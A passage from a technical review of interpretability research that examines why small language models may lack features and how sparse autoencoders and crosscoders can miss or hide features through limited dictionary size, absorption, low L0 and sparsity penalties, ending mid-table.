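The gradients gave more direct evidence of interference. Huang and colleagues identified the neurons in the first MLP layer that mattered most for the comparison task and computed how the full task would change them. In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary text pushed these neurons in a direction almost unrelated to the task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.00008 and a standard deviation of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The push in the smaller model varied from batch to batch and was as large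 as anything the task examples contributed, whereas a steady push toward the task would have helped the model learn it. Some of the difference between the models arises because unrelated directions overlap more by chance when there are fewer dimensions. The analysis covers one task and three model sizes, so it supports the proposed mechanism without ruling out others.

### Undertrained or too small

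A small model can lack a feature because it hasn't trained for long enough, or because no amount of the same data would teach it. Huang and colleagues start from the standard formula for how loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

More data shrinks only B/D^β, so a model is too small, by their definition, if its A/N^α exceeds the larger model's A/N^α and B/D^β combined. Otherwise it is only undertrained. This argument shows that the smaller model lacks something, but not which feature. It also assumes that the formula holds for unlimited data, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

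Researchers can't train a model forever, but they can check whether it has stopped learning. Huang and colleagues extended training of the network without a ReLU from 100,000 to 1 million steps, and it did not improve on the tasks beyond its capacity. In the OLMo models, they compared the loss on the comparison task with the loss on ordinary text. At task frequencies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, all sizes followed roughly the same curve, so larger models only moved along it faster. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, about one example per batch, the smaller models left the curve one after another and levelled off at a higher loss on the task.

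This weakens one of the results on features. For the comparison task, Huang and colleagues measured how features vary with model size at a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, where the smaller models seem only to learn more slowly. Those models could therefore lack the features because they had too little training. The evidence that some models are too small comes from their loss, which levels off at lower frequencies.

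*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence from much longer training. The researchers mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birth city. With the mixture fixed, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew, then rose quickly to above 60% once they passed a critical size. When the mixture was 20% biographies, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times. When biographies made up more than 30% of the data, a model of the same size began to learn them.

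Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem. A model with limited capacity uses it wherever the next unit lowers the loss most, and until a fact is frequent enough, using that capacity on web text lowers the loss more. This resembles the ranking by utility, but counts stored information instead of directions. It predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size. In their experiments the exponent was about 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model with twice the parameters can learn facts about 2.2 times rarer.

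In practice, a model that is too small to learn something can be hard to distinguish from one that would learn it extremely slowly. Gu and colleagues found that the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially as the share of biographies fell. A model just below the threshold might learn the facts eventually, but only after an impractical amount of training. They also measured the models' predictions, not their internal features, so their results show only that the knowledge was missing from the outputs.

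### Not learned does not mean impossible

These experiments support the claim that a given model, trained on a given mixture for a given time, did not learn the feature. They don't show that a model of that size can't have it. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that every network in their first set of experiments could learn, and they note that later training can often teach small models what they failed to learn at first.

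Changing the training data can be enough to make a small model learn what it lacked. When Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture with 1.28 million biographies, it learned almost none of them. When they kept only a quarter of the biographies and repeated those more often, accuracy rose to 24%. Keeping half raised it to 37%, so the model had room for hundreds of thousands of biographies even when it learned almost none. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

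A very small model can also learn modular addition. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a transformer with 2 million parameters to add three-digit numbers modulo 1,000, after teaching it ordinary addition, digit reversal and sorting. Their version is easier in one respect, because the model sees digits instead of arbitrary tokens with secret values. Still, the result shows that small size alone doesn't prevent a model from learning such a task when the task makes up a large part of its training.

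The training data therefore affects how surprising an absence should be. If a concept is common in the training text and helps a lot with prediction, even a small model probably has a feature for it, and a failed search is more likely to have missed it. If the concept is rare and barely improves prediction, it is plausible from the start that a small model has no feature for it. One small model could also have a feature that another of equal size lacks because their training mixtures differ.

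Training a small model to acquire a missing feature may make it worse at something else. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and then trained it further on Spanish. Even with a penalty for changing its earlier predictions, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. The same kind of model, first trained on just 20 tokens per parameter, improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Later training can therefore show that a small model can hold a feature, but not that it can hold the feature alongside everything it has already learned.

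## How many features does a sparse autoencoder miss because its dictionary is too small?

A small model leaves out features that are too rare to be worth learning, and a sparse autoencoder leaves out some of the model's features for the same reason. The autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, and training assigns them to the patterns that most reduce its loss.

Templeton and colleagues saw the effect in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but their largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, covered only about 60% of the boroughs.

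To search for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each of the five most active latents, and a person judged whether any explanation identified the concept as the latent's main subject. An explanation that mentioned only mid-20th-century physicists would not count for Feynman, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would be just enough.

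This search could miss a latent that ranked sixth or had a poor explanation, so the dictionary may contain latents for a few more boroughs than the search found. Sonnet may also represent some boroughs without a separate feature for each, in which case there were no features for those boroughs to detect. The 60% is therefore a rough estimate of the detection rate. It also comes from a very large dictionary, whereas researchers usually search small models with dictionaries of tens of thousands of latents.

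### A rule that links frequency to discovery

To find out which concepts get a latent, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name appears in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In each dictionary, a concept was more than 50% likely to have a latent if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents.

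| Dictionary size | Alive latents | One divided by the alive latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1.0 million | one mention per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | one mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | about 12 million | one mention per 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 12 times as many alive ones. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent for a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens could be counted as dead by chance, so the true number of alive latents may be higher.

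They speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as common as the most common one. Suppose the nth most common concept has frequency c/n, and N alive latents represent the N most common concepts. The rarest concept with a latent then has frequency c/N, which matches the rule if c is slightly below one.

One dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, has 16,384 latents. If all of them are alive, the rule puts the 50% point at about one mention per 16,000 tokens. A word that occurs ten times per million tokens is about six times too rare to reach that point, which would take about 100,000 alive latents. The Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 latents per layer, which would put the 50% point at about six mentions per million tokens.

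The rule may not hold for small models. Templeton and colleagues measured it at one layer of one large model, with dictionaries at least 64 times larger than the one in this example. They also tested only names of things, and it isn't clear what counts as a mention of a feature like "the next noun starts with a vowel". The rule could overestimate how many features the dictionary misses if a small model lacks many fairly common features, because that would leave latents for rarer ones. It could underestimate the number if small dictionaries use a larger share of their latents for grammar and single tokens.

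The curve also doesn't fully separate features the dictionary missed from features the model lacks. The autoencoders were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's training data, so concepts that were rare in one were rare in the other. A rare element may have no latent because it seldom appeared in the autoencoder's training data, or because Sonnet never learned a feature for it. The boroughs are better evidence of missed features, because Sonnet's answers show that it has learned about them.

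### Tests with planted features

Researchers can remove this ambiguity by building artificial activations from features they choose, so that they know exactly which features a dictionary should find.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features with varying strengths. In the more realistic of two versions, the most common features were active in about one of 16 activations and the rarest in about one of 300,000. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents, and training aimed for 20 active latents per activation, so both the dictionary size and the number of active latents were set to match the data.

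The study compared four sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes the total over a batch of activations. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation on its own. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered only 43% of the planted features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

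Explained variance can be high when recovery is low because it gives more weight to features that are active more often. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. A dictionary can therefore miss most features and lose little explained variance. Likewise, the 65% of variance that the Claude dictionaries explained is weak evidence of what share of Sonnet's features they contain.

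If a search detected only 8% of the features present, its failure to find one would be almost no evidence that the feature is absent. But this experiment doesn't show that the detection rate is that low in language models. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 19 other active features add interference of about √19 × 0.1 ≈ 0.44, almost half the strength of a typical feature. Language models have many more dimensions, so the interference may be weaker.

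But interference alone doesn't explain the failures. In the simpler version, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. The data contained enough information to find the features, and the dictionary was large enough, but BatchTopK's training settled on a different solution. Enlarging a dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee that it will recover the missing features.

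### Good scores from random directions

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores could reveal a bad dictionary. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three restricted versions of each. The first had fixed random latent directions. The second could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent fires.

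The scores below are for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country that Paris is in, without changing others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
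| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Latents with nearly fixed directions were also almost as easy to explain as fully trained ones, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match fully trained autoencoders. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because no single restricted version does well on every score. Across models, layers and designs, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

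Latents whose directions stay nearly fixed could still learn a good deal about real features. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

The version with fully fixed directions almost certainly has no latent that points along any given feature, yet its probing accuracy is only 0.03 lower than that of the fully trained version. So when a search fails to find a feature, a high probing score is weak evidence that the dictionary would have had a latent for it if the model had the feature.

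### Larger tests and unreliable benchmarks

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a more realistic test, with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and most belong to hierarchies, as a golden retriever is a kind of dog. The dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, because they assume that real dictionaries are always smaller than the model's set of features. With one latent per feature, a dictionary of that size can cover at most a quarter of the planted features.

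Each latent's score as a detector of the feature it matched best is its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the latent's firings are correct) and recall (how many of the feature's occurrences make it fire). The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the features were almost perfectly readable, but the latents captured them less accurately. The 0.88 is also generous, because it is an average over latents and leaves out the 12,000 or more features that have no latent.

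As in the smaller test, an autoencoder could reconstruct its input well without finding the features. The Matching Pursuit design, which picks its active latents one after another, explained the most variance but matched the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose and its match to the features got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

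The ranking of designs isn't stable either. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark but measured recovery differently, and Matryoshka came last. A researcher can't simply look up a design's detection rate and apply it to a new model.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same planted features to check the standard scores. Two of these scores, which measure how removing chosen latents affects a probe, were unreliable. At some settings, both fell as an autoencoder trained for longer. On one of them, a perfect dictionary built from the planted features also scored below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

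Probing was better, but it could barely distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones. When a probe could use the 16 most relevant latents, its accuracy on single features within the dictionary's range was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, even though the average cosine similarity between latents and their matching planted features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Because such a probe can combine several imperfect latents, its success shows that the dictionary preserves the information, but not that any one latent represents the feature.

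### Why larger dictionaries reach rarer features

The results from Claude and from planted features both suggest that dictionaries pick up features roughly in order of frequency. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a version of this. Suppose that every activation is exactly a sum of K features out of a total of M. Number the features from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active. For a dictionary with m latents, define the tail mass as the combined frequency of all features after the first m:

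T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

The theorem says that the dictionary has a latent close to feature i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

The constant C depends on how close the match must be, but not on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee extends to rarer features.

The basic idea is that a dictionary of the m most common features makes errors only when a rarer feature is active, so its average error is at most proportional to T(m). Any other dictionary with nearly optimal error must meet about the same bound. Missing feature i would add error proportional to pᵢ, so such a dictionary can't miss a feature whose pᵢ is far above T(m). The hard part of the proof is showing that a dictionary can't reconstruct common features well from latents that point in other directions.

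The theorem assumes that the autoencoder uses K latents per input, where K is the true number of active features, and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It also assumes that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others, and that the strengths of active features vary over a continuous range. A second theorem relaxes the co-occurrence assumption for features that form a hierarchy. Even with the right settings, autoencoders trained on data with planted features often failed to find them, so real autoencoders may not meet the error condition.

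The guarantee is also loose. If the frequency of the ith feature falls as 1/i², the tail mass is about 1/m, and the theorem covers a number of features proportional to √m. For 16,384 latents, that is 128 features, up to a constant factor. If frequencies fall as 1/i, as in Zipf's law, the tail stays heavy, and the theorem covers only a handful of features until m is close to M. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of features than the theorem guarantees. The theorem supports the order in which dictionaries find features, but it doesn't give a useful detection rate.

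Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15% were shared. More common latents were more likely to persist in larger dictionaries. This agreement is good evidence that the latents aren't arbitrary, although two autoencoders can agree because they have the same bias.

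Some latents in the smaller dictionary combined several meanings. One of the 4,096 fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these meanings. A researcher who looked for "electrical transformer" in the small dictionary might reject the mixed latent as too vague and report that the model has no such feature.

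### Features that use up many latents

The theorem assumes that every feature is a single direction, but some features, such as the day of the week, lie on a circle or a more complicated shape. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies how these shapes, called feature manifolds, affect a dictionary. An autoencoder can cover a circle with a few broad latents or with many narrow ones that each fire on a short arc. Every extra latent lowers the loss a little. If the feature is very common, another latent for it may lower the loss more than the first latent for a rare feature would.

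Michaud and colleagues treat training as allocating latents among features. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents falls as n^−β. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature was a single direction. With α at 0.5 and β much smaller, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents were used on the manifold.

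A short calculation shows how this can happen. The nth latent on the manifold lowers the loss by about βn^−(1+β), and the first latent for feature i lowers it by i^−1.5. The best allocation makes the two gains equal, so

i^1.5 = n^(1+β) / β

With β = 0.1 and n close to 100 million, i is about 3.3 million. If all features are manifolds and β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the number of latents. With the same values of α and β, ten times as many latents would find only about 5.4 times as many features. If β is larger than α, the number found grows in proportion to N.

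Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real autoencoders, but their experiments give good reason to doubt it. On artificial spheres where all points were equally far from the centre, autoencoders could keep using thousands of latents. When the distance also varied, as it would if a feature can be strong or weak, the autoencoders stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Crowded latents should also point in almost the same direction, but Michaud and colleagues found few latents this closely aligned in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined.

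In the Claude dictionaries too, latents probably did not crowd severely onto a few common features, at least for the kinds of concepts that Templeton and colleagues tested. From about 1 million to 12 million alive latents, the frequency needed for discovery fell as fast as the number of alive latents grew. Crowding should have made it fall more slowly.

### New latents and finer versions of old ones

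A latent that appears only in a larger dictionary may capture something the smaller one missed, or it may be a narrower version of a latent the smaller one already had. Templeton and colleagues found both cases. A San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary became two latents in the next one and eleven in the largest. Both larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest.

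Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a method called stitching to test whether a latent from a larger dictionary adds information that a smaller one missed. They insert the latent into the smaller dictionary and measure the reconstruction error. The error falls if the latent adds missing information, and rises if the smaller dictionary already had that information, because the combined dictionary counts it twice.

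Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the study used cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2 Small, adding a latent to the smaller dictionary usually lowered the error if its similarity to every latent already there was below 0.7. By this criterion, 657 (43%) of the latents in a dictionary of 1,536 were new compared with a dictionary of 768.

One of the new latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary was therefore losing information that GPT-2 Small had.

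A larger dictionary doesn't always make a concept easier to find, though. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents could have one for each colour and each shape, and would use two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine could have one for each combination, and would use only one to describe the same square. The penalty on activity favours the larger dictionary, which has no latent for "blue". Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations when they trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of a first. It broke a latent for Einstein down into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people.

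Peng and colleagues describe latents in small dictionaries as mixtures of the more basic latents in large ones, while Leask and colleagues describe latents in large dictionaries as combinations of those in small ones. The choice of sparsity may explain part of the disagreement. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries all had about 35 to 44 active latents per token, whereas Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents as their dictionaries grew. Until researchers settle the question, searching dictionaries of several sizes is safer than searching only the largest.

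### What a missing latent shows

If a thorough search finds no latent for a concept, the dictionary has no latent dedicated to it at that size. The information may still be spread over several latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state would together specify New York City. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about absorption, in which a latent for a specific concept also represents a more general one. The general concept's latent can then fail to activate even though the information is present.

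The information may also be in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which was up to 35% of the variance in the Claude dictionaries. Researchers can test this by training one probe on the latents and another on the original activations. If only the second succeeds, the dictionary has probably lost the information, but if both succeed, the dictionary has kept it without a dedicated latent. Even without a probe, unusually high reconstruction error on texts about the concept, as with "make sure", suggests that the dictionary may have lost information.

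## How can the pressure for sparsity hide a feature that is present?

A dictionary that is too small mostly misses rare features. The pressure to keep few latents active causes different errors, often in common or general features, and can cause them even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature in the model. Training applies this pressure through the penalty on activity or, in designs such as TopK and BatchTopK, a limit on the number of active latents.

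### Absorption

Some features form hierarchies, in which a specific "child" feature never occurs without a general "parent". For example, whenever a model represents the word "short", the property "starts with S" also holds. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows that an autoencoder can then represent the same activations with fewer active latents by leaving the parent's latent off.

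Suppose that an autoencoder has one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short". Both must fire on the word "short". If training adds the "starts with S" direction to the direction of the "short" latent, that latent can rebuild the activation alone:

| Word | Active latents if the features stay separate | Active latents after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" (two) | "short" (one) |
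| An S word without its own latent | "starts with S" (one) | "starts with S" (one) |

The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the sparser solution has the lower loss. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

They also prove it for a simple case. Let f₁ be the direction of the parent and f₂ that of the child, at right angles and each of length one. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The parent's latent reads the activation along f₁ − δf₂, and the child's latent adds f₂ + δf₁ to the reconstruction. When both features are active, the parent's latent has strength 1 − δ and the child's has strength 1, which gives

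(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total activity is 2 − δ, which is lowest when δ = 1 and the parent's latent is inactive. The penalty in this proof counts only activity. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used also increases with the length of each direction, so the child's latent adds more to it, but absorption still lowers the total from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

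Training produced this solution by itself in an experiment with four features and an autoencoder with four latents. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the common feature's latent switched off whenever the rarer feature was active. Absorption can also be partial. When the rarer feature occurred with the common one only 95% of the time, the common feature's latent stayed on when both were active, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.00.

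Under full absorption, the parent's latent fires only when the parent occurs without a child that has its own latent. If every child has one, the parent's latent never fires. A dictionary could therefore have latents for Paris, Rome and Madrid but none for European cities, even though the model has a separate direction for the parent feature.

### First letters in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They gave the model a few examples of words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the word's activation and picked the latent most similar to the probe. These latents classified words worse than the probes in every dictionary.

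One latent in layer 3 seems to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". The probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it, so the information is present. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

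Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, switching that latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information, but a search that relied on the main latent would have missed it.

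To measure how often this happens, they took all the words that the probe classified correctly. They counted a word as absorbed if the letter's main latents were all inactive and one other latent, pointing partly along the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. Every autoencoder they tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear trend across layers.

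These rates are probably too low, because the count leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly. The count also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the position where the model answers.

Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) reduces absorption but doesn't make the latents reliable. At a low L0, the first-letter latents were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words, while at a high L0 they missed fewer words but often fired on wrong ones.

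Researchers can recognize absorption when a probe detects the property on words where the main latent is inactive and a more specific latent is active. To distinguish this from ordinary splitting, in which, for example, one latent fires on words that start with "L" and another on words that start with "l", they can train a probe on the best latent, then add the next best latents one at a time. In a typical case of splitting, the second latent raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. With absorption, each added latent raises F1 by less than 0.01, because an absorbing latent covers only one word or a few variants of it.

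### Too few active latents

Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off, in which fewer active latents are easier to interpret but reconstruct the activation less accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, the number of features active in the model on an average token. If L0 is set below that value, training mixes features that tend to occur together.

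Suppose, as a simplified case, that two features at right angles, each of strength 1, are both active, but only one latent may fire. A latent that points along one feature leaves a squared error of 1. A latent that points halfway between them leaves no error when both are active and an error of 0.5 when one occurs alone. If the second feature is present on more than a third of the tokens where the first is active, the mixed latent has a lower average error on those tokens.

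Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The fifth feature tended to occur with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the first four features each included some of the fifth, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, those four latents each included a negative amount of the fifth feature instead. Negative correlations are very common in language, since most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

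In a larger test, the data had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 5 mixed features in every latent, and the latents for the most common features were affected most. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features with the same L0. A researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. With an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many latents remained correct.

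Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a form of feature hedging, in which an autoencoder mixes correlated features because it lacks the resources to represent them separately. Earlier work had found hedging in dictionaries with too few latents. Hedging can cause a false null because a mixed latent fires on an odd collection of texts, so its explanation may not name the concept a researcher is looking for.

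They trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, at many values of L0. To test indirectly whether L0 was correct, they projected activations onto the directions of all the latents. If each latent matches one feature, most projections should be close to zero, because most features are absent from any one token. If latents mix many features, the projections spread out.

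In both models, the spread increased sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 probing tasks also peaked at an L0 near 200. The estimated correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250, but most of the public autoencoders surveyed have an L0 below 100.

There is stronger evidence that an L0 far below 200 is too low than there is for any exact value. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the measure of spread hardly changed above 200. The peak in probing performance is also weak evidence, because probing scores differ little between good and mediocre dictionaries. There may be no single correct value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed. A high L0 harmed JumpReLU autoencoders less, possibly because each latent has its own threshold.

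A researcher can recognise an L0 that is too low by training autoencoders at several L0 values and checking whether the spread of projections rises sharply as L0 falls. The average cosine similarity between latent directions can be used instead. Raising L0 late in training does not reliably fix the problem. In the test with 50 features, an autoencoder that started with an L0 of 2 and moved to the correct 11 still had many wrong latents, but one that started at 20 learned the correct features.

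### Features that are active on many tokens

Some features, such as the language of a text, are active on a large share of tokens. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that sparse autoencoders are guaranteed to fully recover a model's features only if those features are extremely sparse.

Let x be the list of true feature strengths and h = Wx the activation, where each column of W is the direction of one feature. Cui and colleagues assume that features sharing dimensions point in opposite directions or form regular polygons, as in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained. They show that the latents of an optimal autoencoder then have the strengths

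ReLU(WᵀWx)

Each active feature lowers the measured strength of features whose directions partly oppose its own. If two features point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, their latents have values 0.2 and 0. The autoencoder does not cause this error. The activation is the same as if the first feature had strength 0.2 and the second were absent, so no tool could recover the second feature from it.

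If three features lie at equal angles in a plane and have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the autoencoder's latents are 0.3, 0 and 0. Equal amounts of all three features cancel out, so the activation is the same as for strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The autoencoder missed the second feature, which a better method could have found.

If the features are so sparse that only one is active at a time, nothing cancels and recovery is complete. Cui and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 200 artificial features in 20 dimensions. As they made the features sparser, each latent responded to fewer of them.

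The theorem has limited implications for a single common feature, because it covers reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty and assumes that all features are equally common. For a pair of opposite features, however, the formula holds at any frequencies, because the reconstruction is always exact. Suppose one is active on half of all tokens and the other, independently, on one in a thousand. The latent for the common feature is correct on 99.9% of the tokens where that feature is active, while the latent for the rare one is too weak or silent on half of the tokens where it should fire. A common feature may therefore hide its rare neighbours more than it hides itself.

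The better evidence that sparsity hides common features is that absorption reduces the activity of the more common parent feature's latent, and that a low L0 damaged latents for common features. If a search finds no latent for a feature that should be active on many tokens, a linear probe is a good next step because it has no sparsity constraint and a common feature provides plenty of labelled examples.

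A researcher can check for interference between features by comparing texts in which the concept occurs alone with texts in which it occurs alongside many others. If the latent activates less strongly in the texts with many concepts but a probe detects the concept equally well in both, the autoencoder is losing the feature. If the probe also gets worse, the features probably interfere in the model's own activations.

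Cui and colleagues propose weighting the reconstruction error toward activation entries that seem to mix fewer features. On Pythia-160M, this raised the latents' average explanation score by 3.8 percentage points. Since Heap and colleagues found similar explanation scores in trained and random networks, a higher score doesn't show that the method recovered any missing features.

### A feature that seems to exist in only one of two models

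Sparsity can also create false differences between models. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once, usually a base model and the version that its developers trained further to act as a chat assistant. On each token, latent j has one strength fⱼ but two directions, uⱼ for the base model and vⱼ for the chat model. The crosscoder rebuilds the two activations as

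base: a + Σⱼ fⱼuⱼ  chat: b + Σⱼ fⱼvⱼ

where a and b are constant. If uⱼ is less than about a fifth as long as vⱼ, researchers label the latent "chat-only". The label amounts to a claim that the base model lacks the feature.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this label can be wrong. Both result from the usual penalty, λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖).

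They call the first error Complete Shrinkage. If a feature is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. Suppose a feature contributes an amount c to a model's activation and the crosscoder keeps an amount r. With squared error and a penalty of weight λ, the loss is (c − r)² + λr, which is lowest at r = c − λ/2, or at zero if c is below λ/2. If λ is 0.6, a contribution of 1.0 in the chat model shrinks to 0.7, while a contribution of 0.3 in the base model shrinks to zero. The latent then looks chat-only, although the base model has the feature at 30% of its strength in the chat model.

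The other error, Latent Decoupling, can occur when both models represent a concept in the same direction but on partly different texts. Ideally, the crosscoder would use three latents, one for texts where the concept is active in both models, one for the chat model alone and one for the base model alone. It could also use only two, a "chat-only" latent that fires whenever the concept is active in the chat model and a "base-only" latent that does the same for the base model. If the concept has strength α and its direction has length one, the costs are:

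| Where the concept is active | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | One active, penalty 2αλ | Two active, penalty 2αλ |
| Chat model alone | One active, penalty αλ | One active, penalty αλ |
| Base model alone | One active, penalty αλ | One active, penalty αλ |

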